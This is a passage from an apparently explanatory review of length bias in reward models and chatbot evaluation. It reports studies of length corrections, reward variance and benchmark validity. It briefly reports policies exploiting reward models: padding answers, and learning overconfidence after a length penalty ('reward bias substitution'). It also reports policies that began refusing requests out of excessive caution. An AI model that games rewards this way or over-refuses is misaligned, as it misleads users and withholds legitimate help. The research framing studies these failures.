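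### Removing length from reward-model training

The same problem arises when developers remove length bias from a reward model during training. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) tested two existing remedies on the WebGPT comparisons. The first, which Singhal and colleagues had tried, balances the training pairs by length. The second, ODIN, trains the reward model to produce separate scores for length and quality, then discards the length score.

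They also propose a third method, ALBM, which keeps both scores and lets the prompt decide how much length should count:

reward = quality score + w(prompt) × length score.

An extra output of the reward model computes the weight w from the prompt alone. It could learn, for example, that a request for a simple explanation of a hard topic needs a longer answer than a narrow factual question does.

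The table shows how often each reward model disagreed with the labellers. The last column is calculated from the two error rates, giving both groups of pairs equal weight.

| Training method | Overall accuracy | Errors where labellers chose the longer answer | Errors where labellers chose the shorter answer | Accuracy with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 58.2% |
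| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 59.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 57.9% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 61.5% |

Bu and colleagues call pairs where labellers chose the longer answer "length-sensitive" and the others "length-neutral". Both existing remedies for length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the errors on length-sensitive pairs. The researchers conclude that the remedies suppress a legitimate preference for length.

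The split depends only on which answer won, although the labels suggest two kinds of prompt. If labellers chose the longer answer because it was correct and the shorter one was wrong, the pair still counts as length-sensitive. Two pairs with the same prompt can end up in different groups. A reward model that always picked the longer answer would get every length-sensitive pair right and every length-neutral pair wrong. Removing a model's preference for length will therefore almost inevitably raise its errors on length-sensitive pairs and lower them on length-neutral ones.

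The fall in overall accuracy comes mostly from the mix of pairs. Labellers chose the longer answer in more than half of them, so a reward model that favours longer answers gets extra pairs right. When pairs where labellers chose the longer answer and pairs where they chose the shorter one are weighted equally, balancing the data raises accuracy by 1 point and ODIN lowers it by 0.3. Differences this small mean little, because the published accuracies and error rates also imply a slightly different mix of pairs for each method. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the two remedies removed useful content, since they may just have stopped the reward models from copying the labellers' bias.

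ALBM's improvement is more convincing because it remains under equal weighting. ALBM also beat both remedies on two other datasets and with two other base models. But it was less accurate than standard training in three of those four tests, so setting the weight according to the prompt reduces the accuracy lost by correcting for length but doesn't reliably eliminate that loss.

Bu and colleagues then trained a policy with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare the results with those of the policy from standard training. The policy from balanced data wrote answers less than half as long (125 tokens against 261), and it won 25% of the comparisons and lost 45%. GPT-4o's bias toward longer answers could explain some of that, but it can't easily explain the result for the ALBM policy, which also wrote shorter answers than the standard one (228 tokens) and still won 37% and lost 28%.

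### Recent reward models that penalise long answers

Fein and colleagues avoided the problem with Bu and colleagues' split by using the short and expanded versions of the same correct mathematics solutions, described earlier. The incorrect solution in each comparison was about as long as the short correct one. A reward model unaffected by wordiness should choose the correct solution equally often whether it is short or expanded.

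The table shows how often five reward models did so, before and after removing the verbosity direction from their activations:

| Reward model | Short correct answer: before | Short: after | Long correct answer: before | Long: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-based (older) | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
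| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa-based model scored 83.7% on mathematics, where always choosing the longer answer would score nearly 100%. Removing the verbosity direction lowered its accuracy to about chance, so the model had been relying on length.

The four recent models had the opposite problem. The Allen Institute's model chose the correct answer 25 percentage points less often when it was long. The correction reduced that gap to 6 points without harming accuracy on short answers. It reduced the Llama-based Skywork model's gap only from 7.5 points to 5.5.

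The long versions may deserve some penalty. A solution to a school problem rarely needs 477 words, and the 8-billion-parameter model that expanded the solutions may have added mistakes or confusing explanations. But at least in mathematics, a reward model penalizes length too much if it ranks a wrong answer above a right one because the right one is wordy.

These models don't penalise length everywhere. On RewardBench 2, the other three give longer answers higher rewards, as the Llama-based Skywork model does, with rank correlations between 0.30 and 0.47. The correlations pool all prompts, so part of this may come from prompts that call for long answers. The correction raised the Allen Institute model's correlation from 0.37 to 0.44, even though it made the model fairer to long answers in mathematics. A single correlation between reward and length therefore doesn't reliably show whether a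 reward model needs correcting, or in which direction.

Fein and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to each of 807 mathematics questions. Their correction raised the DeBERTa-based model's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4% and changed the other models' accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Length calibration lowered the Allen Institute model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%. That model's rewards had almost no correlation with length among answers to the same question (0.03), and calibration raised the correlation to 0.15, creating a bias in favour of long answers.

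The activation method can overcorrect too. On AlpacaEval prompts, it improved the choices of four reward models, but the Allen Institute model's corrected choices won only 46.2% of length-controlled comparisons with its original ones. For this test, Fein and colleagues found the verbosity direction by comparing the two longest and two shortest of 64 sampled answers to each prompt. These answers differed in content, unlike the mathematics pairs, so the direction may have included useful detail as well as wordiness.

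Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two causes of overcorrection. Reducing the correction solves the problem if it was too strong, but generally not if it targets a feature that carries some real information about quality. Trying several strengths and measuring true quality at each can help tell the two causes apart.

### Reasons to adjust anyway

An imperfect adjustment can still be better than none, because a developer can raise a raw win rate just by telling the chatbot to give more detail. Dubois and colleagues argue that a benchmark shouldn't depend heavily on such instructions, since readers usually take the score to describe the model alone.

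They also point out that a feature can predict quality well until people start optimising for it. Even if length correlates with quality in today's data, it may not among chatbots tuned for the leaderboard.

This argument supports publishing an adjusted score alongside the raw one. The instruction to be detailed, relevant and logical raised GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate to 70.2% and left its length-controlled win rate at 49.4%. At matched length, people preferred the new answers 58.9% of the time, which suggests a moderate improvement that the raw score overstates and the adjusted score doesn't show. A large gap between the two scores is a good reason to look at the answers.

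### What evaluators should report

Evaluators should report a chatbot's raw and adjusted win rates together, along with the average length of its answers and the baseline's. Including the estimated length coefficient and its margin of error would show how strongly the adjustment depends on length and how certain that estimate is. Evaluators should also give separate results for different kinds of prompt, since an average over requests for proofs and for simple facts can be wrong for both. If a chatbot's answers are almost always longer than the baseline's, evaluators should warn that the adjusted score is an extrapolation.

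Reports on a reward model should give its accuracy separately for pairs where the better answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter, along with an average that weights the two groups equally. Any correlation between reward and length should be calculated among answers to the same prompt. If the developers applied a length correction, results at several correction strengths would let readers see whether a weaker correction works better.

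None of these figures distinguishes padding from content, so evaluators also need a sample of edited answers. They could make two versions of a complete proof, one with extra words but no new information and one with a necessary step removed. A good reward model should score the padded version about the same as the original or slightly lower, and the incomplete version clearly lower. Repeating the test after a length correction would show whether the correction reduced the reward for padding or the penalty for leaving out the step.

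## What happens when models are optimised against these rewards

A reward-model benchmark helps a developer only if the reward models that score well on it also produce good policies. Ordinal accuracy predicts results fairly well when developers use the rewards only to pick or rank answers, and less well in reinforcement learning. The evidence on length corrections is more limited. Training on corrected rewards has produced shorter answers with higher length-controlled win rates, but corrections have also made some policies worse in ways the usual test scores did not reveal.

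### Perfect accuracy and slow training

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from differences between the rewards of the answers it is likely to write. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure these differences by reward variance, which is half the average squared difference in reward between two random answers from the policy. Suppose a policy writes a good and a bad answer equally often. Rewards of 3 and 1 have a variance of 1, while rewards of 2.1 and 1.9 have a variance of only 0.01, although both pairs give the good answer the higher reward.

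Their first theorem concerns policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO. It sets a minimum on the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The minimum is proportional to 1/∛V, where V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Dividing V by 1,000 makes the minimum ten times as long. The same limit applies to improvements in the answers' true quality. When likely answers all get nearly the same reward, the gradient, which determines how training changes the policy's weights, is close to zero. The proof shows that the gradient also can't grow quickly, so training stays slow for a long time.

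Even a perfectly accurate reward model can make this variance arbitrarily low. In a second theorem, Razin and colleagues prove that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one that trains it fast. The inaccurate model gives one good answer a far higher reward than all the others, which it ranks wrongly. The proof assumes exact gradients, which real training can only estimate from samples, and a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer.

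The formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty describes the policy that training would eventually reach. These theorems describe how long training takes to make progress, which matters because developers usually stop after a few passes through the prompts.

To test the theory on real language models, Razin and colleagues needed a true reward they could compute, so they used the reward model ArmoRM in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own answers rather than an existing dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's rewards without changing their order. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they used each reward model to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO.

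| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed version of ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes, one of the learned reward models even raised it more than ArmoRM itself, although ArmoRM defined the true reward. The advantage was temporary because the true reward levelled off sooner with learned reward models, and it can fall if training continues.

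After one pass, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 for accuracy on the dataset's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlations don't show that accuracy does harm, because they come from a handful of reward models, including one built to be perfectly accurate but to improve the policy slowly. Razin and colleagues warn that the relationship can differ with other reward models.

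A length bonus increases reward variance, so high variance isn't a sign of quality. If the lengths of a policy's answers have a standard deviation of 300 characters, a bonus of 0.002 points per character adds 0.36 to the variance. If differences in quality contribute only 0.25 and are unrelated to length, more than half of the total variance of 0.61 comes from length. The policy would learn quickly, but much of what it learned would be to write longer answers.

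Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models, though they didn't measure length. One of the four, RM-Gemma-2B, had low accuracy (65.4 on RewardBench) but the highest reward variance for every policy. Training against it produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned, but not the largest rise in the true reward. Which reward model worked best depended on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every developer.

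### The evidence in favour of accuracy

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) provide the main evidence that accuracy does predict training results. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), combines 16,038 votes from the Arena with sampled answers to problems that have checkable solutions. They tested nine leading reward models on it and then used each to train a policy.

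The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model ranked the answers to each prompt. Its top answer became the chosen one in a DPO pair, and the answer at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. Arena visitors cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies and some unmodified Llama models over six days in September 2024.

The policies' ratings ranged from 1,172 to 1,216, with margins of error of about 10 points. The starting model was rated 1,178, so the best reward model added 38 points, while four of the nine added nothing. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between PPE's scores and these ratings. Accuracy on pairs of answers predicted the ratings better than the other measures they tried on the human votes, including several that compare whole rankings of chatbots. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively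 with the ratings.

With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The true correlation may also be lower, because Frick and colleagues compared many combinations of measures and subjects before identifying the best ones.

A shared taste for long answers could also have raised the correlation, since Arena visitors supplied both the benchmark's labels and the final ratings. When Frick and colleagues used style-controlled ratings as the outcome, the correlations for the human votes fell slightly, while those for the problems with checkable solutions didn't change. This suggests that style accounts for a small part of the link. A reward model gains little on the checkable problems by favouring length. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably scores answers by length alone, picked the correct answer in 46% of pairs overall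 and 31% of the programming pairs.

### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning compared

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict performance in both main uses of a reward model. For best-of-N, they generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, most of which test mathematics, knowledge, coding or instruction following. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the best answer to each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its selected answers was 0.87.

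RewardBench 2 also used each of 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO, starting from an early version of the chatbot Tülu 3 that averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Reward models with very low RewardBench 2 scores gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that performed about equally well, roughly matching a DPO version of Tülu 3 that averaged 60.3.

Some reward models that scored high on RewardBench 2 did much worse in PPO when they came from a different fine-tuned version of Llama than the policy, or had been trained on a different kind of prompt. The mismatch in Llama version did more harm, and weakening the KL penalty didn't eliminate that harm. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern for other reward-model benchmarks. They recommend copying the training recipe of a top reward model rather than downloading the model itself.

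Two other experiments, both summarised by Lamparth and colleagues, support the same conclusion. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025), Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of error and used each for best-of-N and PPO. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the result was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Ivison and colleagues (2024) used four reward models to train the same Tülu 2 policy with PPO. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score (79.8) produced the worst policy, and one that scored 73.6 produced the best. But the policies' averages differed by only 1.2 points, and each came from a single run.

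Liu and colleagues report that scores on RM-Bench, which varies the length and formatting of right and wrong answers, correlate strongly with the performance of policies after PPO. If so, a reward model's resistance to style would matter in training as well as on the benchmark. But according to Lamparth and colleagues, this check covered only four reward models. With four points, a correlation of at least 0.9, positive or negative, would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

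| Study | Reward models | Use of the rewards | Measure of the outcome | Link with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best of 16 | Seven benchmarks | 0.87 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Labels for DPO | Arena votes | 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-N | A second reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | A second reward model | 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine benchmarks | Levels off |
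| Razin and colleagues | About 6 | RLOO, one pass | ArmoRM's reward | −0.28 to −0.51 |

How developers use the rewards explains much of this disagreement. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the rewards. So did the DPO pairs in the PPE experiment, which used each reward model only to rank 16 answers. Accuracy measures order, so it has a good chance of predicting the result in both cases. PPO and RLOO also respond to the size of the gaps between rewards, and they change the policy during training, so the reward model soon scores answers unlike those it scored at the start.

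The source of the test answers also matters. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, reward models that were accurate on the dataset's answers but not on the policy's own answers tended to train the policy badly, and the true reward often started to fall. A length bonus can cause this failure if a benchmark pairs answers of similar length but the policy's own answers vary in length.

### Training on length-calibrated rewards

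If a length bonus distorts training, removing it should produce better policies. Huang and colleagues tested this with DPO in four settings, labelling the preference pairs once with the original rewards and once with length-calibrated ones. Calibration raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by 7 to 10 points (from 41.8% to 51.4% in one setting) and shortened the answers.

The length-controlled win rate somewhat favours policies trained with calibrated rewards. Calibration and the win rate both remove an estimated effect of length, so the policy is trained towards nearly the same goal that the win rate measures. The regression behind the win rate can also score short answers too highly, as the comparisons at matched length showed.

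But shorter answers alone probably don't explain gains this large. When Dubois and colleagues told six chatbots to be concise, the length-controlled win rate fell for all six. The DPO policies improved on that measure while writing less, so calibration probably improved the content of their answers, at least as GPT-4 Turbo judges it.

Huang and colleagues also ran the trained policies on eight other benchmarks, which can reveal damage that AlpacaEval would miss. Lamparth and colleagues later surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference training. The only losses of true quality they list for length calibration come from their own retest of it.

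### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues trained policies with GRPO and a direct penalty on length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was the policy, trained with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model in four runs at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8. At λ = 8, an answer loses 8 points for every extra 100 tokens. That is a heavy penalty, because a closely related Skywork model scores right answers on RewardBench 2 an average of 10.68 points higher than wrong ones.

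They then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with no answer options. On TriviaQA, the policies also stated how likely each answer was to be right. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
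| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| Expected calibration error (points) | 26 | 25 | 30 | 41 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The heavier penalty shortened the answers as intended and left MMLU accuracy unchanged, but TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points while the policy became slightly more confident. Without the penalty, TriviaQA accuracy and confidence stayed close to the starting model's, so training alone didn't cause these changes. Two sycophancy tests, which measured how often the policy changed its answer when a user pushed back, showed no clear change.

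When a correction removes one way of earning reward, training reinforces others that remain more strongly, which Lamparth and colleagues call "reward bias substitution". Earlier studies found that reward models tend to score confident answers highly and penalise correct answers that express doubt. Expressing doubt takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and the policy may learn to sound confident as an easy way to earn reward.

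The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Lamparth and colleagues didn't check whether the reward model gave the more confident answers higher scores during training. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points at λ = 8, but 15 of the 19 extra points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. So the main effect was that the policy got more answers wrong, which the small rise in confidence doesn't explain.

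The experiment is also a harsh test of length correction. Training without the penalty lengthened the average answer by only 12 tokens, partly because answers couldn't exceed 256 tokens. At λ = 8, answers ended up 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's, so the penalty did much more than cancel the growth. At λ = 4, which returned answers to about their original length, the loss of accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. The results are good evidence against penalising length heavily with an arbitrary coefficient, but weaker evidence about the effect of subtracting a measured length bonus.

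Miao and colleagues (2025) had earlier found a different side effect when they used the same kind of penalty in PPO with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Win rates still fell late in training, and the policies had started to refuse requests out of excessive caution. The paper gives examples of these refusals but doesn't measure how often they happened or compare them with the results of training without the penalty.

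### Correlations across prompts and within them

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested length calibration using best-of-64 instead of training. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models picked the answer it scored highest, before and after calibration. As described earlier, calibration nearly eliminated the pooled correlation between reward and length across AlpacaEval prompts, but not the correlation among answers to the same prompt, which is what affects best-of-N.

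The earlier example of a simple fact and an essay showed that fitting one curve to all prompts can strengthen a length bonus. It can also reverse one. Suppose a reward model adds 0.001 points per character and gives these rewards to four answers of equal quality:

| Prompt | Length (characters) | Reward | Reward after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | 200 | 1.2 | 0.10 |
| Simple fact | 400 | 1.4 | −0.12 |
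| Essay | 2,000 | 5.0 | 0.12 |
| Essay | 2,200 | 5.2 | −0.10 |

The essays have much higher rewards for reasons unrelated to length, perhaps because their topic is easier for the reward model to score. A straight line fitted to all four points therefore rises by 0.0021 points per character, twice the real length bonus. Subtracting this line reduces the pooled correlation between length and reward to zero. Within each prompt, however, the longer answer scored 0.2 points higher than the shorter one before the correction and scores 0.22 points lower after it, so best-of-N now picks the shorter answer for both prompts instead of the longer one.

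Something similar happened in the re-test. The table shows the average correlation between reward and length among the 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, how often the answers chosen after calibration beat those chosen before it, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation: before | After | Length-controlled win rate of the new choices | GSM8K accuracy: before | After |
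|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-based (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | 71.5% | 67.9% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 71.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 65.8% | 66.2% |

Calibration turned a mild preference for long answers into a preference for short ones in all three Skywork models. On the mathematics problems, it had the opposite effect, leaving all five reward models favouring longer answers. The direction of the error depends on the mix of prompts and can't be seen in the pooled correlation.

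The effects on quality were small and mixed. Two win rates were significantly above 50% and two significantly below, but all were within 2 points of it. The within-prompt correlation didn't predict which reward models would benefit. Skywork's smallest model ended up with the strongest preference for short answers, yet its choices improved the most. One reason may be that the length-controlled win rate is not entirely neutral on length.

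These results look much weaker than Huang and colleagues' gains of 7 to 10 points. The two experiments differ in several ways, so it's hard to say why. DPO trains the policy on thousands of pairs, while best-of-N only selects among answers the policy has already written. The recent reward models in the re-test also already had little length bias within prompts. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the older DeBERTa-based model had the strongest bias, and calibration improved its win rate by only 0.4 points. Lamparth and colleagues also used a single correction strength and didn't try weaker ones.

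### Why a fixed test set can't tell a good correction from a bad one

Lamparth and colleagues argue that better benchmarks of the usual kind wouldn't have caught these failures. They prove (Theorem 3.9) that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the benchmark knows the true quality of every answer. The theorem applies even to scores that take the size of the rewards into account, so it is separate from the point that rescaling rewards changes training but not accuracy.

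The proof constructs four cases. As in the paper's earlier example, the reward model adds up an answer's length, confidence and quality, although only quality matters. The correction removes length, leaving confidence plus quality. All four cases have the same reward model, correction and test answers, so each benchmark gives the same score in all four.

The cases differ only in the starting policy, whose longer answers tend to be better in some cases and worse in others. Under a KL penalty, rewarding length also changes whatever correlates with length in the policy's answers. If ρ is the correlation between length and quality under the starting policy, the optimal policy's average quality is (1 + ρ)/β with the original reward and 1/β after the correction, so the correction changes average quality by −ρ/β. Similarly, it changes average confidence by −κ/β, where κ is the correlation between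 length and confidence.

With β at 1 and suitable correlations, the four cases are:

| Correlation of length with confidence (κ) | Correlation of length with quality (ρ) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
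| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the last case, the starting policy's longer answers are usually better, so the length bonus was accidentally raising quality, and removing it loses that benefit. In the first case, longer answers are usually worse, so removing the bonus helps. Benchmark scores can't be used to distinguish the two cases because the benchmark's test answers don't come from the policy and don't have the same correlations between length and quality.

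Lamparth and colleagues use the label "harmful substitution" whenever quality falls and some other irrelevant feature changes, whether that feature increases or decreases. Confidence falls in the third case, but it rose in their GRPO experiment.

The theorem shows that four such cases exist, but not how often real benchmarks mislead. Accuracy can still be informative on average, as the correlations with best-of-N results suggest. The proof uses bell-shaped features and rewards that are simple sums so that the results have exact formulas. It also assumes that training reaches the best possible policy under the KL penalty.

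Its most important condition is that the test answers come from somewhere other than the starting policy. If they come from the starting policy and β is known, a tester can predict the result of training without training a model. The tester weights each answer by exp(reward/β), once with the original reward and once with the corrected reward, and compares the weighted averages of quality. This works poorly when training would favour answers that the starting policy almost never writes, because the sample will contain few or none of them.

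The theorem doesn't apply to length-controlled AlpacaEval or the Arena, because they score answers that the trained policy wrote. With a reliable judge, either could show that quality rose in the first case and fell in the last. But both measure only how much people or a judge like the answers, not features such as confidence, so neither could distinguish a success without side effects from one with them.

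Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a tester can identify the outcome by measuring the policies trained with and without the correction, provided the tester measures true quality and every irrelevant feature. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the outcomes are defined by changes in those quantities. The hard part in practice is measuring true quality and deciding which features to track.

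None of the 30 papers in their survey reports enough to confirm an improvement without side effects. Twelve tested trained policies or selected answers and found an improvement, but they didn't check a stated list of other features. None measured confidence, the feature that changed in the GRPO experiment.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with best-of-N or a short reinforcement learning run, using at least two starting policies of different origin, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. Best-of-N takes less compute, but it doesn't account for the size of the gaps between rewards. A correction that makes those gaps too large or too small could therefore pass a best-of-N test and still cause problems in reinforcement learning.
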